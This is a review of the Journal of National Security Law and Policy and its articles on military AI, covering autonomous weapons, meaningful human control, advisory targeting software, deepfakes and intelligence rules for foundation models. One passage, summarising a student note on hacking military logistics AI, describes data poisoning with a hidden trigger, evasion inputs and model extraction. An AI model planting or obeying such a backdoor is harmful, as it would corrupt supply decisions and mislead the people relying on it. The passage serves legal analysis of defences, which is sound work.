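# The Journal of National Security Law and Policy on military AI

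## The journal, its editors and its readers

The Journal of National Security Law and Policy (JNSLP) is an American law journal on the law of defence, intelligence and counterterrorism. Georgetown Law and Syracuse University jointly publish it three times a year. It has mostly covered surveillance, detention, war powers and cyber operations. Since 2015 it has also carried a small number of articles on artificial intelligence, including weapons that choose their own targets, software that advises commanders, and intelligence agencies' use of language models.

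### Origins

National security scholars created the journal in 2003, with support from the American Bar Association's Standing Committee on Law and National Security, but the first issue came out in 2005. Powerbase, a wiki, gives June 2005 as the founding date, which fits the date of the first issue. The line "Published since 2003" on JNSLP's own website is wrong if "published" means in print.

The inaugural issue opened with *Why a Journal of National Security Law & Policy?*, an essay by the dean of the University of the Pacific's McGeorge School of Law, the journal's first home. Parker (2005) blamed two groups for the troubled legal response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Judges, practising lawyers and law professors had regarded national security as outside their field, while security experts had seldom studied the constitution and sometimes had only a layperson's grasp of the law.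 The journal was meant to get the two groups talking to each other. The bar association's committee helped to pay for the first issue, and John Cary Sims and Stephen Dycus edited it. Parker also acknowledged a forerunner, the defunct *Journal of National Security Law*.

Syracuse joined McGeorge as co-sponsor in 2009, and Georgetown became co-publisher with Syracuse in 2012. Parker, Sims and Dycus remain on the editorial board ex officio.

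### Peer review and the board

JNSLP sends manuscripts to outside experts for review, whereas students choose the articles at most American law journals. Under JNSLP's submission rules, an editor first checks whether a manuscript suits the readership, and manuscripts that pass go to two anonymous reviewers. The reviewers include board members, law professors, academics from other disciplines, and people from the military, intelligence, law enforcement and civil liberties communities. Students still have a large role, with the student editor-in-chief overseeing fact and citation checks. The preferred length is 7,000 to 10,000 words, which is short for an American law article.

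The journal also holds symposia, including one on military justice in 2021, and publishes student notes. Its submission rules list articles, essays and book reviews but not student notes, so it is unclear whether notes go through the same outside review. That matters here because students wrote two of the AI pieces discussed below.

William C. Banks was editor-in-chief in November 2025, according to JNSLP's website. In August 2026, the board included several people who write on military technology or on the law of armed conflict, the rules on how war may be fought. Rebecca Crootof has written on who should answer for harm that autonomous weapons cause, and Laura Dickinson on military AI and on the private contractors that armed forces hire. Sean Watts works on the law of armed conflict. Gary Corn, a former judge advocate (a lawyer serving in the US armed forces), has also published in the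 journal. *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* (Corn, 2021) discusses how new technology shortens the time that officials have to decide.

### How far it reaches

The journal claims to be the only peer-reviewed journal in the world that deals solely with "security law and policy issues". The *Journal of Law and Cyber Warfare* also presents itself as peer-reviewed, in text on the bookselling site Bookwire, but it covers only one part of the field. Oxford University Press's *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* is a stronger counterexample because it is peer-reviewed and covers the law of armed conflict, arms control and collective security. JNSLP's claim may be true, but only if "security law" means mainly American domestic security law. Georgetown's catalogue entry uses the narrower wording "national security law and policy", which is easier to defend.

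The other claim is that JNSLP is "one of the most frequently cited peer reviewed journals". It comes with no ranking or figure. The claim is also narrow, because it excludes the student-edited reviews that dominate American legal citation.

There is little other evidence of readership. JNSLP's former website displayed view counts for its five most popular posts, none of which was about AI. The counts ranged from 6,600 to 7,600, the highest being for an article on the National Security Agency and private telecommunications networks. They exclude anyone who read an article through a legal database, so they understate the audience by an unknown amount. The journal has also printed a testimonial from a reader who uses its cybersecurity symposium issue for research and clinic preparation. The journal points to no court ruling, congressional report or military directive that relies on its AI articles.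 If those articles have influenced government, they probably did so through the people who write and review for the journal, and such influence is hard to trace.

The student-edited *Harvard National Security Journal* is a useful comparison for JNSLP, which is peer-reviewed. In *Editors' Preface*, its founders, Williams and Siders (2010), recalled proposing the Harvard journal as students. In 2013 it published "Out of the Loop", in which Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that the law of armed conflict does not forbid autonomous weapons as such. Scholars on both sides of that question have responded to the article ever since. In 2023 the journal published Kevin Jon Heller's criticism of the way opponents of autonomous weapons idealise the human soldier, followed by an online symposium of replies that closed in May 2025 with Heller's response. JNSLP's archive contains no comparable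 exchange about AI, so on this subject, at least, peer review has not brought a journal more attention than student editing.

### What it has published on AI

Judging by titles and topic labels, the journal published at least eight pieces on AI between its first issue and late 2026, seven in numbered issues and one online only. None were in the early volumes, which covered torture, detention, covert action and then cybersecurity.

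| Subject | Pieces | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | 2015, 2021 |
| AI that advises on the use of force | 2 | 2019, 2026 |
| Deepfakes | 2 | 2022 (online), 2024 |
| Military logistics | 1 | 2024 |
| Intelligence law | 1 | 2026 |

The two pieces on weapons are by Toscano and Miller. Deeks, Lubell and Murray wrote the 2019 article on advice, and DiNapoli wrote the 2026 one. The table leaves out an article on the US–China semiconductor dispute (Vol. 16 No. 1), which bears on AI only through the chips AI needs, and Corn's article, which is more about the speed of decisions than about any one technology. The pace of publication has picked up a little, with half of the eight pieces dating from 2024 or later. The journal filed two pieces in Vol. 16 No. 2 (2026) under "Artificial Intelligence", having filed earlier ones under headings such as "Emerging Technology" or "Laws of War".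 In late October 2026 the issue archive had a heading for Vol. 16 No. 3 but no articles under it.

The journal has treated deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound) mainly as a threat to elections and public debate. *Deepfake 2024* (2024) connects deepfake political advertisements with *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision that allowed corporations and unions to spend money on elections independently of candidates. The 2022 online piece is about deepfakes and disinformation in the United States.

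"The Collection Fallacy" is a 2026 student Comment about a mismatch between old intelligence rules and new software. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep or share information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and certain organisations) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applied those rules to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. An agency that buys a commercial model does not "collect" the model's training data if it cannot access that data in its original form, but an agency that trains a model further on protected information must follow all its procedures, including those on querying, retention and dissemination.

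Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that these duties make no sense for a model, because training adjusts numerical weights and files no records. The argument goes through the Defense Department's procedures one at a time:

- *Retention.* The department may keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. If one document in a training set falls due for deletion, no reliable method removes its influence from the model, and the agency may have to retrain the whole thing.
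- *Dissemination.* Anyone who uses the model would need clearance for all the documents behind it, possibly millions. Nor can an agency share "less" of a model, as it could send a shorter memo.
- *Querying.* The 2024 guidance extends query rules to prompts, although a prompt sets off statistical generation and looks nothing up.

Feldman predicts that cautious agency lawyers will therefore steer their agencies away from training their own models. Instead, the agencies will buy commercial models that they cannot inspect, or attach a searchable database to a model without training it, which complies with the rules more easily but may perform worse. Feldman proposes a safe harbour for models that demonstrably do not memorise, have passed adversarial testing and filter personal information out of their answers. In the longer run, Feldman argues, the Attorney General's procedures should distinguish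 storing a document from learning from it.

The mismatch is real, and the retention example is the most persuasive of the three. The premise is less secure, because Feldman concedes that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially frequent or unusual ones, and a file on a named individual may well be unusual. Whether a model "stores" its data is then a matter of degree, and the retention rule has some purpose. A safe harbour based only on outputs would also let an agency use what a model had learned from Americans' data to draw inferences about them, as long as the model didn't repeat a record. The forecast about cautious lawyers is plausible, but Feldman names no agency that has dropped a project. The one adapted model in the Comment, Scale AI's Defense Llama, was trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, and it already runs on classified networks.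 The rules seem to constrain models trained on protected information, a narrower class than in-house development as a whole. The intelligence director's office promised to revisit the guidance every six months but had published no revision when Feldman wrote.

*Zero-Day Delivery* (Mohr 2024), a student note, examines which American laws would apply to someone who hacked a machine-learning system that plans deliveries of military fuel, parts and ammunition. Mohr distinguishes three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns. In Mohr's hypothetical example, a hidden trigger makes the software halve the ammunition going to the Indo-Pacific when European Command orders 10,000 gallons of fuel. In evasion, the attacker feeds a trained system an input that looks normal to people but that the software misreads. In model extraction, the attacker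 records enough inputs and outputs to build a copy of the system.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies mainly to unauthorised access to a computer or damage to it. Mohr concludes that it covers most data poisoning, since the attacker usually has to break in to reach the training data. It does not cover poisoned data that an attacker leaves on the open internet for a developer to gather. Nor does it cover evasion, because the tricked system keeps working normally afterwards, or extraction, because copying a model from its outputs involves no break-in and damages nothing. Trade-secret law does not prohibit extraction either, as it expressly permits reverse engineering. Mohr wants Congress to widen the statute's definition of "damage" to include impairment of a system's output. To guard against the remaining attacks, Mohr recommends that the military avoid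 open-source training data and keep its systems' outputs secret.

The gap for evasion may be smaller than Mohr thinks. The statute already defines damage as impairment to the integrity of "data, a program, a system, or information", so a prosecutor could argue that a falsified supply order is corrupted information. Mohr acknowledges that, under the amendment, investigators might mistake a system's ordinary errors for crimes. Researchers who trick models to test them could also face prosecution. The most likely attackers of American military logistics are foreign states, whose hackers American courts can seldom reach, as Mohr also acknowledges. This difficulty suggests that requiring defence companies to secure their systems and report intrusions, through contract terms the note also discusses, would do more good than a new offence.

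### The legal terms

Most of the journal's other AI articles depend on two bodies of international law that are easy to confuse. The law on the resort to force governs whether a state may use force. The UN Charter prohibits force between states, with two main exceptions: the Security Council may authorise it, and a state may defend itself against an armed attack. The law of armed conflict governs how the fighting is done, and it binds both sides whether or not their resort to force was lawful. A state can therefore comply with one body of law while breaking the other.

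Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most for AI. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no ratio, so the attacker must make a judgement before the attack, on the information then available. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three rules. The United States has not ratified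 it but accepts the core of these rules as binding customary law.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires its parties to conduct a *weapons review*, a legal check on whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts these reviews under its own policy. Software complicates them because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

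Writers on military AI often describe human involvement in terms of a "loop". Mohr's definitions are typical. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person does something, such as approving a shipment or a strike. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can change what the system does except by switching it off. Because these labels describe a system's design, readers can infer little from them about how much attention the person pays. Many states and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", but states have not agreed on a definition of it.

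The US Department of Defense uses different terms in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes *operator-supervised* systems, which a person can halt before they do unacceptable damage, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Because the distinction depends on who selects the target, a homing missile can be semi-autonomous even though it steers itself. Software that proposes targets but fires nothing is not an autonomous weapon system under this definition, even if an officer approves each proposal very quickly. The directive requires designs that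 let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

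## Two articles on autonomous weapons

Serving judge advocates wrote both of JNSLP's articles on autonomous weapons. *Friend of Humans* (Toscano, 2015) argues that the United States should develop such weapons because they could come to obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes a test for how much control a commander must keep over them. Neither author supports a ban, and the journal has published no article that argues for one.

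### Toscano's case for development

Toscano, a navy lawyer, begins by distinguishing a robot's autonomy from human free will. A robot is autonomous only to the extent that it performs steps without human input, within limits that its designers set. Some older weapons already do a good deal by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot at incoming missiles without an operator. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which guards the demilitarised zone, also has an automatic mode, though a person still held the authority to fire when the article appeared. The sentry gun recognises raised arms as surrender, but it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy.

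The weapons Toscano has in mind would need far better sensors and software to tell a rifle from a stick, and a fighter from a bystander, sometimes by behaviour alone. He concedes that no such software existed in 2015, and his conclusion holds only if it is developed. He also borrows three safeguards from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. An "ethical governor" would block any attack that broke programmed legal limits, and would allow other attacks only if the weapon's orders required them. An "ethical adaptor" would make the weapon more cautious after it detected a mistake of its own. A "responsibility advisor" would make people explicitly accept responsibility before they used the weapon or overrode one of its limits.

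No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so he applies the ordinary rules. Under these, reviewers check whether anyone can aim the weapon at a military target, whether its effects can be limited, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. He thinks autonomy does not make a weapon fail any of these tests, because aim depends on the sensors, while effects and injuries depend on the munition. He responds to the worry that the weapon might be uncontrollable by saying that people will design and test it, and that the military would not deploy a weapon it could not control. That last claim is a prediction about how armed forces behave, and it is least reliable when a state fears losing a war.

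On distinction, Toscano does not claim that a machine of his day could pick out an insurgent without a uniform in a crowded street. He suggests cautious defaults for the meantime, such as treating unidentified people as civilians or holding fire until someone shoots at the weapon. The weapon could also operate mainly where there are few civilians, such as the open sea.

Proportionality is harder to program because it requires a value judgement. He would have people make that judgement before the mission, by setting the military value of the target and a ceiling on civilian harm. During the mission, the weapon estimates the likely harm, perhaps with the method the US military already uses for collateral damage, and compares it with the ceiling. If the estimate is too high, the weapon requests guidance, returns to base or turns to a secondary mission. But a target's value can change within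 the hour. A bridge, for example, matters much less once the enemy column has crossed it. He admits that a person may need to revisit the figure mid-mission, but nobody can do so if the enemy has jammed the link.

The most attractive part of the article is about fear. In 2003 American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf, in Iraq, killed seven women and children in a vehicle that did not stop after warning shots. Toscano argues that an armed robot could have warned the driver from further away, tried flares and dazzling lasers, and then disabled the vehicle. It could even have waited for the occupants to shoot first, since its destruction would cost only money. This argument requires a commander who is willing to lose equipment, but not a machine with better judgement than a soldier's. However, a remote-controlled robot would bring most of the same benefit, because its operator is not in danger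 either. Toscano also points out that robots record what they do. He gives the example of a British marine whom a court was able to convict of killing a wounded Afghan because investigators had recovered helmet-camera footage. But weapons that don't choose their own targets can carry cameras too.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch made the early case for a ban in two reports, and Toscano answers both. *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in present-day wars. *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) added that such weapons would kill arbitrarily, leave victims without a remedy because nobody would be accountable, and offend human dignity by leaving the decision to kill to an object. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at Notre Dame, reached a similar conclusion in "Banning Autonomous Killing", arguing that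 law and ethics require a human being to make the decision to kill, at or close to the time of the killing.

Part of this dispute is about a factual question, whether machines will ever be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If they never can, the law of armed conflict already rules out most uses of them. Toscano replies that the critics treat the limits of current technology as permanent, and he notes that the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading critic, would drop the objection if robots could make the distinction. This reply challenges the claim that machines can never do so, but it doesn't show that they will be good enough, and his own case is also a forecast. Progress since 2015 supports him in one respect, since software now routinely recognises rifles in images. But deciding whether a man without a uniform is taking a direct part in the fighting is still a legal judgement,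 often made on little evidence, and people get it wrong too.

The two sides also disagree about whether autonomous weapons would make wars more likely. The philosopher Peter Asaro expects governments to start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die. Toscano answers that political, economic and legal consequences restrain governments regardless of technology. Toscano also argues that every long-range weapon has made fighting easier, including the crossbow, which Pope Urban II banned in 1096. The crossbow example doesn't refute Asaro's worry, though it shows that the worry is old.

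Toscano says much less in reply to the dignity argument, which is a matter of principle. He dismisses the 2014 report as speculation about future technology, but by that argument a perfectly accurate machine would offend dignity just as much as an inaccurate one. A person can also accept everything he says about soldiers' anger and fatigue in combat and still hold that only people may decide to kill.

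Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Toscano criticises at length, later identified a weakness in the principled case against autonomous weapons. He argues in *Robots and respect* that the strongest argument that they fail to respect an enemy's humanity works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, the argument has to rest on conventions about what respect requires, and those conventions can change. This point helps Toscano, who insists that an autonomous weapon is always a weapon and never an agent. He is less consistent elsewhere, when he imagines a weapon refusing an order to kill a wounded insurgent.

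O'Connell's requirement is the clearest difference between the two sides. In Toscano's method for proportionality, people set the values beforehand and the weapon applies them later, perhaps after circling for hours. Toscano regards this as human judgement carried out by a machine. Under O'Connell's requirement, the human decision comes too early to count, and better sensors would not change that.

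### Miller's definition of meaningful human control

At the UN talks, the US delegation objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" obscures the real difficulties, and preferred to ask whether a weapon carries out the intentions of its commanders and operators. Miller, an army lawyer, keeps the phrase but proposes defining it in a way the United States could accept, as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command.

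The argument starts from existing practice, in which no commander supervises every pull of a trigger. The law holds commanders responsible for the operation as a whole, which they direct through planning, training, rules of engagement and limits on where and when their forces may fight. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. They must also look for information that is reasonably available, so avoiding bad news is no defence. The doctrine extends up the chain of command to senior civilians.

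Miller then substitutes the weapon for the troops. The table lists the original elements alongside his equivalents, including one element for which he offers none.

| Element | Commander of troops | Commander using an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Orders and discipline | Power to fix at least where and when the weapon operates |
| Knowledge | Reports of crimes, or signs that should have prompted questions | Test results, training and earlier malfunctions |
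| Prevention | Training, supervision, higher approval for risky attacks | Distance from civilians, no-fire areas, human supervision where needed |
| Response | Report and punish | Investigate and report, then correct, restrict or withdraw the weapon |
| A subordinate's crime | Required | Not discussed |

This places three demands on designers. Commanders must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. They must be able to limit when and where it operates. And investigators must be able to find out why it did something unexpected, which requires what Miller calls "understandable AI". He acknowledges that in 2021 engineers often could not reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. Without that ability, he writes, commanders would probably have to restrict such weapons severely or stop using them. Taken literally, this condition could exclude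 some of the weapons that armed forces most want.

His main example is an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks. If tests show that it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks much less often than people do, a commander might need few extra controls, and choosing it could even count as a precaution to protect civilians. If its error rate is slightly worse than a human's, she could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and keep civilians out with roadblocks. Attack helicopters with human pilots would cover the towns. To use the weapon nearer to houses, she might have to load a list of places it may not fire on, or have a person supervise it. If the enemy might jam the link to the supervisor, she would need to decide beforehand whether the weapon should keep attacking or stop when it loses contact.

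The amount of control therefore depends on the weapon and the place, and can be very small. Miller would allow a weapon to select and attack targets with nobody watching if the commander had good reason to trust it in those conditions. His definition is clearer than the phrase it explains. It measures the weapon against human performance but leaves open the hardest question, which is how much worse than a human the weapon may be.

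### A strike that goes wrong

The article doesn't describe the tank-hunter making a mistake, so the following case is hypothetical. A commander confines the weapon to ten kilometres of rural road between midnight and four in the morning, with roadblocks at both ends. A lorry carrying an excavator joins the road from an unmarked farm track. The weapon misidentifies the excavator's arm as a tank gun and fires, killing four civilians.

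According to Miller, liability depends on what each person knew or should have known. If the test report had warned that the weapon confuses construction machinery with tanks, and the commander never checked for side roads, she failed to take reasonable precautions and may be criminally liable. If headquarters had left the warning out of her training, a higher commander may face discipline instead, although she could still be held responsible for what she should have found out herself. If no test had revealed the problem, nobody is liable for this strike, but the commander must report it and high-level specialists must investigate. If she sends the weapon out the next night as though nothing had happened, she can no longer call a similar error unforeseeable.

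Rebecca Crootof described unforeseeable errors by autonomous weapons as a gap in accountability. Miller replies that an error is unforeseeable only the first time it happens, and that the gap exists for all military technology. When a satellite-guided bomb malfunctions and hits a house, the pilot and the commander have probably committed no violation, but they must find out what went wrong before they rely on such bombs again.

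The comparison holds for a real malfunction but is less convincing for the excavator, because the tank-hunter may have worked exactly as its designers intended. A weapon with a known rate of false identifications will eventually hit civilians if commanders use it often enough, so they can foresee such errors without knowing which vehicle will be next. "The first time" is also hard to define. If the weapon later destroys a mobile crane in heavy rain, investigators could treat that as the same fault or a new one. An armed force with hundreds of identical weapons might also repeat the first error in several places before anyone finished investigating it.

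### The missing crime

The main objection to the model is that command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes that subordinates commit, and a machine has no intentions and cannot commit a crime. Additional Protocol I refers to a breach by a subordinate, and the statute of the International Criminal Court refers to crimes by forces under a commander's control. In the excavator case, no soldier meant to attack civilians, so there may be no crime for which the commander could share the blame.

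Miller does not answer this objection. He deals with errors that nobody could foresee, but he assumes throughout that a weapon's wrongful attack can take the place of a soldier's war crime. Toscano at least concedes that a weapon is not strictly a subordinate, but he argues that its commander controls it like any other equipment and is liable for failing to correct violations that she knew or should have known about. In a footnote he also allows that a fatal mishap might count as an accident rather than a violation, which is the same objection in another form.

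This objection has partial answers. If a human operator deliberately uses the weapon against civilians, the operator is the subordinate and the doctrine applies as usual. Commanders can also be liable for their own acts, such as launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. That standard is much higher than "should have known" and would seldom cover carelessness. Toscano points out that negligence can be enough for dereliction of duty under the US military code, so military law covers more cases. For the rest, he relies on administrative penalties. His example is an aircraft that tries to identify an insurgent leader by face and voice but kills the man's twin, a visiting doctor. Nobody made an error in design or planning, but a commander might still be reprimanded or lose a command.

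States can also pay compensation. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States paid Iran $131.8 million in a settlement. Crootof has proposed a more general rule, under which states would be liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. That rule would fit the excavator case better than command responsibility does. The objection weakens Miller's claim about criminal accountability much more than his definition, because a commander can have a duty to understand, confine and investigate a weapon whether or not its errors are crimes.

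### The law in late 2026

Both authors worked from the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09. The 2023 reissue kept the requirement of human judgement, so it affects neither argument. No further revision had come to light by early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have made one. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for the definitions to be updated, which suggests that they had not changed by then.

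The organisation around the directive is changing faster. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June to speed up their adoption of AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed such a command, and that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months after his proposal. The command would be a natural place for the specialist investigators Miller wants.

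The UN talks produced no new law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to begin this year. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked the negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says both American and Russian opposition weakened the text, which does not settle whether any future measures would be binding.

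In 2015 Toscano supported his case by noting that the International Committee of the Red Cross had not joined the calls for a ban. Since 2021, however, the committee has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such rules might allow the tank-hunter, since it targets vehicles, but would prohibit an autonomous sniper of the kind Toscano recommends.

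## Two articles on AI that advises commanders and governments

Autonomous weapons act at the end of a chain of decisions, and JNSLP's two articles on advisory software deal with earlier decisions. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, discuss software that helps a government decide whether to use force at all, a decision governed by the law on the resort to force. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, mainly discusses software that helps a commander find targets in a war already under way. Deeks and colleagues find the phrase "meaningful human control" appealing but too vague to help, while DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt it.

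### Software and the decision to use force

The first article appeared online in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Its authors had in mind systems that find statistical patterns in past data. They expected governments to use these systems to predict attacks, respond to cyberattacks automatically, and work out how much force self-defence requires. They also expected enemies to try to fool the systems.

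Prediction is hard because the software learns from correlations, and states have suffered relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945, no two of them much alike. Cyberattacks are easier to detect because they leave measurable patterns in network traffic. A program that counter-attacks automatically must classify the intrusion correctly, since only an armed attack justifies force in self-defence, and must keep its response necessary and proportionate. Such programs act so fast that if two states both run them, the states could be in an armed conflict before anyone in either government knows it. Deeks and colleagues would limit automatic responses to the smallest effect that stops the intrusion, add an alarm, and leave any wider counter-attack to political and military leaders. Directive 3000.09 imposes no such limit, because both its 2012 and 2023 texts exempt cyber systems.

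Programmers who build software that recommends how much force to use have to put law into code. A state may use only the force it needs to defeat an attack, but governments disagree about what that means, and a new administration may reject its predecessor's reading. The programmers would have to settle such questions, probably without legal training. The software would also reflect the views of the state that built it, since a government with a permissive reading of the UN Charter would train it on examples that suit that reading. The article recommends that lawyers work alongside the developers, that governments decide beforehand what error rates they can accept, and that users learn what the software cannot do.

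An enemy could also exploit the software, for example by routing a cyberattack through a third country and planting fake messages there, so that the victim's system attributes the attack to that country and strikes back at it. Attribution can also fail without such deception. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, code running on servers in State A causes deadly explosions at power stations in State B. State A denies having written the code but refuses to shut it down. Deeks and colleagues leave open whether State B could lawfully fire a missile at the servers without knowing who is behind the attack.

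They are firmer about responsibility, arguing that a state answers for its software as it does for its officials and cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do. This avoids the main difficulty in Miller's account of command responsibility, because a state can break the law without any individual having committed a crime. They concede in a footnote that an algorithm may "get it wrong" without making a diligent state liable. That is doubtful when the mistake is an attack on an innocent neighbour, because the Charter prohibits the force itself, not just its careless use.

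### A predicted attack

Suppose a prime minister receives a software estimate that a neighbouring state has a 90% chance of attacking. That figure may be only the share of past attacks that the software would have caught, in which case the chance of an attack now could be far lower. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 tense episodes ended in an attack. Software that flags 18 of those 20, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, raises 67 alarms, 49 of them false, so an alarm means a 27% chance of attack. No government has anything like 1,000 comparable episodes to test its software on.

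Even an accurate 90% estimate would not settle the legal question. The traditional test for using force before an attack was set out by Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, who wrote in 1842 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. Using force against an attack that is likely next month, and that diplomacy might still prevent, fails this test. Some lawyers accept a looser test, under which a state may act in the last feasible window before the attack. Under either test, the prime minister needs to know when the attack will come and whether anything short of force would stop it.

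Deeks and colleagues give "90%", with no explanation, as an example of an output that people might trust blindly. They want the software to show its evidence, such as satellite images of troops, stockpiled weapons and the neighbour's conduct in earlier crises. Advisers could then add information the software lacks. They might know that the neighbour is bluffing, as Deeks and colleagues suggest Iraq was when it moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s, or suspect that someone forged the intercepted messages. The government would also have evidence to present to the Security Council afterwards.

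This would help, but it may not do much about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. A leader who overrules a correct warning could lose a city, and a plausible list of reasons might make it easier to defer to the computer. The article's remedy is to train people to resist the bias. When one program's output feeds another, small errors can also build up, and officials make the final choice from options that software has already narrowed.

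A special issue on AI and the decision to go to war took up these questions in January 2026, with 13 research articles and an introduction. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, keep the distinction between automated self-defence and software that advises leaders. (This is Steven Miller of Harvard, not the army lawyer.) Their main addition is that, because large language models write fluently, leaders may mistake their output for considered judgement, defer to it more readily, and feel less responsible for the result. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements to supply models for American defence and national security work. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", citing intelligence agencies' existing use of AI and reports that contractors have tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks. This evidence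 makes their forecast plausible, but it does not show that any government has gone to war on such advice.

### Four faults in "human in the loop"

DiNapoli, an army judge advocate, wants the Pentagon to stop describing AI in terms of a loop. He first objects that nobody can say which loop is meant. A driver who sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. The US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an unmanned aircraft that takes direction from a pilot in another plane, raises the same difficulty. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, who wrote *The Centaur's Dilemma*, thinks a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to use it.

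The label "in the loop" also sets no standard for what the person does. It would apply equally to someone who had an hour to study the evidence and to an operator of the army's C-RAM gun, which detects and tracks incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. The operator may authorise the shooting, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing a button near the limit of human reactions.

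The third fault is that the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The system was in a backup mode that let one station take the steering from another, and the crew became confused after control passed from the helm to the station beside it. Nobody who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced consequences. The ship's software was conventional automation, but AI would confuse operators in more ways.

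DiNapoli considers the last fault the most fundamental. He argues that people who talk of a loop start with the machine and then fit humans around it, when war is a human activity and the machine is a tool. This is the weakest of his four complaints, since a commander could use the word "loop" and still treat the machine as a tool. He would instead judge human-machine systems as a whole, from design to use, but he keeps much of what he rejects, since two of his three kinds of control are, as he says, roughly a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

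### The gap in Directive 3000.09

His more practical argument is about target-recommendation systems. American doctrine divides planned targeting into six steps, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. AI can do much of the second step, target development, in which analysts sift intelligence to identify possible targets. But the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

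The directive would not cover an American system like Israel's Gospel unless the military built it into a weapon. In 2023 the Israeli military described Gospel as a tool that quickly recommends targets, which an analyst should match against a separate human identification. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, Israel used to run short of good targets in its wars, but with AI it could find new ones faster than it could attack them. Some of those reports also included doubts about the quality of the targets and predictions of greater risk to civilians.

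The US Army has tested similar software. In a 2020 exercise, a ground station called TITAN combined data from many sources and passed it to Prometheus, which recognised threats and generated coordinates. A third system, FIRESTORM, then matched weapons to the targets. Together, the three systems do most of the work that comes before a strike. Michael Meier, an army law-of-war adviser, has pointed out that none of them is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover them and weapons reviews would probably miss them too.

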